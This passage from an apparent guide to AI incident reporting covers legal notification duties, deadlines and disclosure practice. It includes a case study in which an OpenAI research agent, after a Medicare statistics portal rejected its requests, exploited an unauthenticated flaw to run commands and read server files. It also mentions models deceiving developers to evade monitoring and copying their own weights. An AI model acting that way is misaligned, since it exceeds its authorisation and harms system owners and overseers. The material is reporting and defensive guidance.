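The number of incidents is a poor measure of whether a review worked. If the shop averages two incidents a year, it has a 41% chance of having one or none in the next year even if nothing has improved. The team can get results faster from tests it can repeat, such as timing how long staff need to cut off a tool or measuring the share of harmless test injections that the monitor catches. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed research on monitoring AI in use. It recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods such as incident monitoring, so for now most teams will have to choose their own measures. The shop could plant 20 test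 injections a month and record how many the monitor catches and how long the on-call engineer takes to respond. If the results are no better after three months, the head of customer service should reopen the review.

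## Notifying affected people, authorities and the public

A post-incident review can take weeks, but some people need to hear about an incident on the day the organisation discovers it, usually before anyone knows the cause.

### Whom to tell first

The incident lead can plan the notices by answering three questions in this order.

1. *Who can still protect themselves if they hear now?* A customer can change a leaked password, and a company can close the hole through which an agent broke into its server. These people need a call or message the same day. The urgency isn't always obvious from the data. A leaked address is a nuisance to most people but a danger to someone hiding from a violent partner, and the furniture shop can't tell which of its customers that is.
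2. *Which legal deadlines are running?* Different laws count from different moments, such as learning of a breach or deciding that it matters to investors. The team should therefore write down the time at which it learned each important fact.
3. *What does the team know well enough to say?* It sorts its findings into confirmed, probable and unknown. A first notice can include all three if it labels them.

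This order prevents a distant deadline from delaying an urgent call. A law may allow 15 days for a report, but a thief can use a stolen password within a minute. People at risk still need a notice even when no law requires one.

### One event under several laws

One incident can require reports under several laws. Suppose an attacker plants text that hijacks a hospital's scheduling assistant. The assistant emails one patient's record to a stranger and cancels another patient's urgent operation, and the second patient becomes seriously ill. Data protection law applies because a stranger received the record. Cybersecurity law may apply because the attacker interfered with a hospital's systems, and AI law may apply because the assistant's action harmed a patient. Each law has its own reporting threshold, deadline and recipient, and a report to one authority usually doesn't fulfil the duty to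 report to the others.

The table lists the main duties as they stood in December 2026. It leaves out most rules for particular industries, such as the 72-hour reporting duty for cleared US defence contractors that Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* mentions.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how the data is used | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware | Data protection authority |
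| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation | Breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Organisations in important sectors, including cloud providers | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber authority or response team |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread harm | Market surveillance authority |
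| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency if life is in danger |
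| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material | Public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| California breach law | Businesses holding certain data on Californians | Someone acquires that data without permission | 30 days from discovery | The people affected; also the attorney general if there are more than 500 |
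| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA), not yet in force | Many companies in 16 sectors | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA |

### Europe's deadlines and the 2026 changes

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when an organisation becomes aware of a breach. European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, which allows a short investigation after the first alert. The 72 hours include nights and weekends. If a supplier that handles data for the organisation discovers the breach, it must tell the organisation without undue delay, and the 72 hours normally start when the organisation is told.

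In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority of a breach from 72 to 96 hours, and requiring notification only for breaches likely to create a high risk. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, included both changes in the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October 2026. The Council rejected the Commission's proposal for a single EU-wide entry point for incident reports and wants each country to run its own, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. None of this is law yet. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its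 own position.

The higher threshold would affect the furniture shop more than the extra day would. When its assistant sent five order histories to a stranger, the customers faced some risk, so under the present rule the shop should report the breach if it has European customers. Under the proposed rule, it could probably conclude that the risk wasn't high and not report it. The shop already has to tell customers only when the risk is high, so they might hear about the breach only if it chose to tell them.

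The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. The EU adopted the AI part of its Omnibus package on 29 June 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, 2 August 2028. Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, is outside the postponed chapter but has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

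The developers of the largest general-purpose models got no such delay. They have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Act gives no number of days, so the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, supplies them:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
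- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm.

Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

### The American rules

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Besides incidents that kill or injure people, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Of the duties in the table, this one is closest to the federal agencies' idea of a control incident. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 and largely adopted California's definitions, but kept a much shorter deadline, so a developer that works in both states should plan to report within 72 hours.

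The securities rule is unusual because its deadline of four business days runs from the company's own decision that the incident is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, so it can't extend the deadline by putting the decision off.

The final rule for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has not yet been issued. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies above small-business size in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. However, Mondaq notes that CISA may narrow the proposed scope after objections from industry and Congress. Until the rule takes effect, most private companies can report to CISA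 voluntarily.

### Stolen weights, and injections that leak nothing

Three of the rules expressly mention model weights. The Code of Practice counts their exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether a thief copies them or the model copies itself. SB 53 covers accessing, altering or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. New York's amended definition appears to have the same limit.

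If a spy stole a Californian developer's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer could therefore have no duty to report the theft to the state. This is a serious gap, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt. More general rules may fill part of it. A listed company would probably have to disclose the theft of its main model as material to investors, and the GDPR could apply if the weights contained memorised personal data or the thief also took customer records.

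Prompt injection doesn't trigger any of these duties by itself, because they depend on what the injection caused. If planted text makes a chatbot insult a customer, the deployer has nothing to report. But if it makes the chatbot change a customer's delivery address, that may be a personal-data breach even though nothing leaked, since the GDPR covers unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure. An injection that disrupts a power company's control systems could fall under NIS2. Companies don't have to report failed or harmless injections, so authorities will learn little about how common attempts are from mandatory reports.

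### An incident discovered on Monday at 09:00

In an invented example, a listed company develops a frontier model, has signed the Code of Practice, and runs a support assistant in Europe and the United States. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, a monitor raises an alert about a large outbound transfer.

| When | What the team learns | Deadline that starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, 09:00 | Data has left, but nobody knows what it was | None for certain |
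| Monday, 15:00 | An intruder copied conversations of 6,000 people in Europe and 900 in California, many about illnesses | GDPR: authority by Thursday 15:00, affected people without undue delay. California: affected people by 10 February. NIS2, if it covers the company: warning by Tuesday 15:00 |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | The intruder also copied the model's weights | Code of Practice: Sunday 17 January |
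| Wednesday, 17:00 | Senior managers decide that the incident is material to investors | SEC filing: Wednesday 20 January, because Monday the 18th is a public holiday |
| Friday, 10:00 | Police link an injury to someone's use of the stolen model | New York: Monday 18 January, 10:00. California SB 53: 30 January |

The company could argue that its GDPR deadline is 15:00 on Thursday, because at 09:00 on Monday it had only an alert, and it didn't confirm the leak until 15:00. Working towards 09:00 on Thursday would be safer, since a regulator may ask why confirmation took six hours and the extra time is of little use to the company. If the people whose medical details leaked could act on a warning on Tuesday, the company shouldn't wait until Thursday to warn them.

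The first notice will be incomplete, and the GDPR expressly lets an organisation provide information in phases. On Tuesday morning, the company could send the data protection authority a notice that covers these points:

- What happened: an intruder copied support conversations, and the company confirmed this at 15:00 on Monday.
- Who is affected: about 6,000 people in Europe, a figure that may rise.
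- What the data contains: names, email addresses and conversations, some of which mention health.
- What could follow: blackmail, or convincing fraud that refers to a real illness.
- What the company has done: closed the account the intruder used, saved the logs and begun writing to the people affected.
- What it doesn't know: how the intruder got the account, and whether they copied anything before Saturday.
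- Whom to contact, and when the next update will come.

The people affected need a shorter notice, with details of which of their conversations leaked, a warning that a caller who mentions their illness may be a fraudster, and a way to reach a person at the company. They don't need a theory about the attacker, which may turn out to be wrong.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to an online portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on the 19th in Canberra) the portal rejected some of its requests, and the agent then discovered that it could get the server to execute its commands by submitting them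 through the portal's public interface, with no need to log in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review of past agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability and informed the national cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. They took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese,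 announced the breach on 24 September.

| Interval | Length |
| --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 35½ hours |
| From reading it to taking the portal offline | 4 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| From the email to the public | 14 days |

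The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. Anyone who found the vulnerability could have used it, and apparently only OpenAI knew about it. A two-line message on 12 August that named the portal and the interface would have let Services Australia take it offline a month earlier. The agency might never have found the breach by itself, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed.

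Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The second complaint is only partly fair, because the agency had set up that mailbox for security reports and left this one unread for a day and a half. Still, a company whose agent has broken into a government system should do more than a member of the public sending in a tip. OpenAI could have phoned the Signals Directorate and checked that the right people had the message.

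The delay also risked the loss of evidence. The TechRadar columnist notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI sent its email on day 84. If the portal had kept its logs for only 90 days, the first records of the breach would have been deleted around 16 September, the day after the agency confirmed the vulnerability.

The government made claims before it had the evidence to support them. A briefing for the minister on 18 September reported no evidence that anyone had accessed personal information, but the agency was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's email described. The briefing also said the breach had no regulatory implications. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both parties agreed. A short delay to coordinate statements is reasonable, but a victim shouldn't be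 able to block publication indefinitely when other organisations may face the same attack.

In October Kwon admitted to a parliamentary committee in Sydney that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The review behind those notices covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day. If OpenAI waited for the whole review before notifying anyone, the early victims would lose their logs and the chance to repair their systems in time.

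OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which the government is considering. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would already notify the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". A law would make such promises enforceable. It should also name a recipient who is on duty at night, so that someone reads an urgent email when it arrives.

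CISA's own reporting channels failed in a similar way. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a researcher found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository and sent nine emails that went unanswered. CISA learned of the problem on 15 May, when a journalist asked about it. That July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to publish a security contact, keep security reports separate from customer support, and acknowledge them within two or three business days. That is too slow for a report that an AI agent has already broken into a system.

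### Sharing what the law doesn't require

Most near-misses fall outside the duties in the table, but sharing them could help other organisations prevent incidents. Under the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, developers should first meet their legal duties, then voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review adds that these reports should focus on what the agent did without permission, why it did so and which system it compromised. Developers should also notify organisations whose systems an agent exploited on the way to its final target.

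AI companies share information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its slides, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this continuing exchange from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority within a set time. Members share information about vulnerabilities (such as jailbreaks), threats to their models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum isn't involved in mandatory reporting.

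The forum advises governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally create reporting duties. This concern is reasonable, because if telling a competitor about a new jailbreak could start a legal deadline, a company's lawyers may well advise it to keep quiet. The forum also warns against deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in this, since they would have to meet the deadlines, and OpenAI's experience in Australia is evidence against this warning. A law can require a brief first notice within days and allow weeks for the analysis, as the Code of Practice does.

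The TechRadar columnist urges deployers to publish their near-misses too, because a laboratory can see which calls its agent made, but only the company that received them can see their effects. Deployers have no established place to send such accounts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a community for exchanging lessons and will examine what information about AI incidents organisations need to share.

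### When publication could help an attacker

The federal agencies want developers to tell the public about incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA. But an early announcement can alert attackers to an unpatched flaw. Aim Security held back its research on EchoLeak until Microsoft had deployed a fix, while Adnan Khan published the flaw in Cline before it was fixed because he couldn't get a useful reply. Neither choice was clearly wrong, since silence also left Cline's users exposed.

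An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by giving different audiences different details at different times.

| Audience | When | Include | Hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations an attacker or agent reached | The same day | The route in, times, accounts and network addresses | Other victims' identities |
| Authorities | As soon as there is something useful to report, and always by the deadline | Confirmed facts, open questions, risk to others | Personal data they don't need |
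| Other developers and security teams | Once the known victims can act | The technique and traces to search for | Customers' conversations |
| The public | As early as feasible | What happened, who should do what | Working attack instructions, until a repair is available |

The email address used to send a prompt injection is usually safe to publish, and other companies can search their own archives for it. The full text of the injection is more useful to imitators, so the team might share it privately at first. Announcing a theft of model weights may lead more people to look for the copy, but the provider still has to warn its customers, because they may face attacks that the thief has practised on it. If the provider is secretly monitoring accounts that are distilling its model, it can delay the public statement until it blocks them, as long as the delay doesn't endanger anyone.

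A listed company can leave technical details out of its SEC filing on an incident if they would hinder its response. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety, but the company can't delay the filing simply to avoid embarrassment.

Public statements also need a date and a plan for corrections, because the early figures will change. The furniture shop might write: "On 24 March our assistant emailed some customers' order histories to an outside address. We have confirmed five cases, contacted those customers and switched off the assistant's email tool. We are still checking earlier conversations and will update this page by 6 p.m. tomorrow." If the shop then finds a sixth case, it should add the new figure and the time of the change, and leave the original figure visible.
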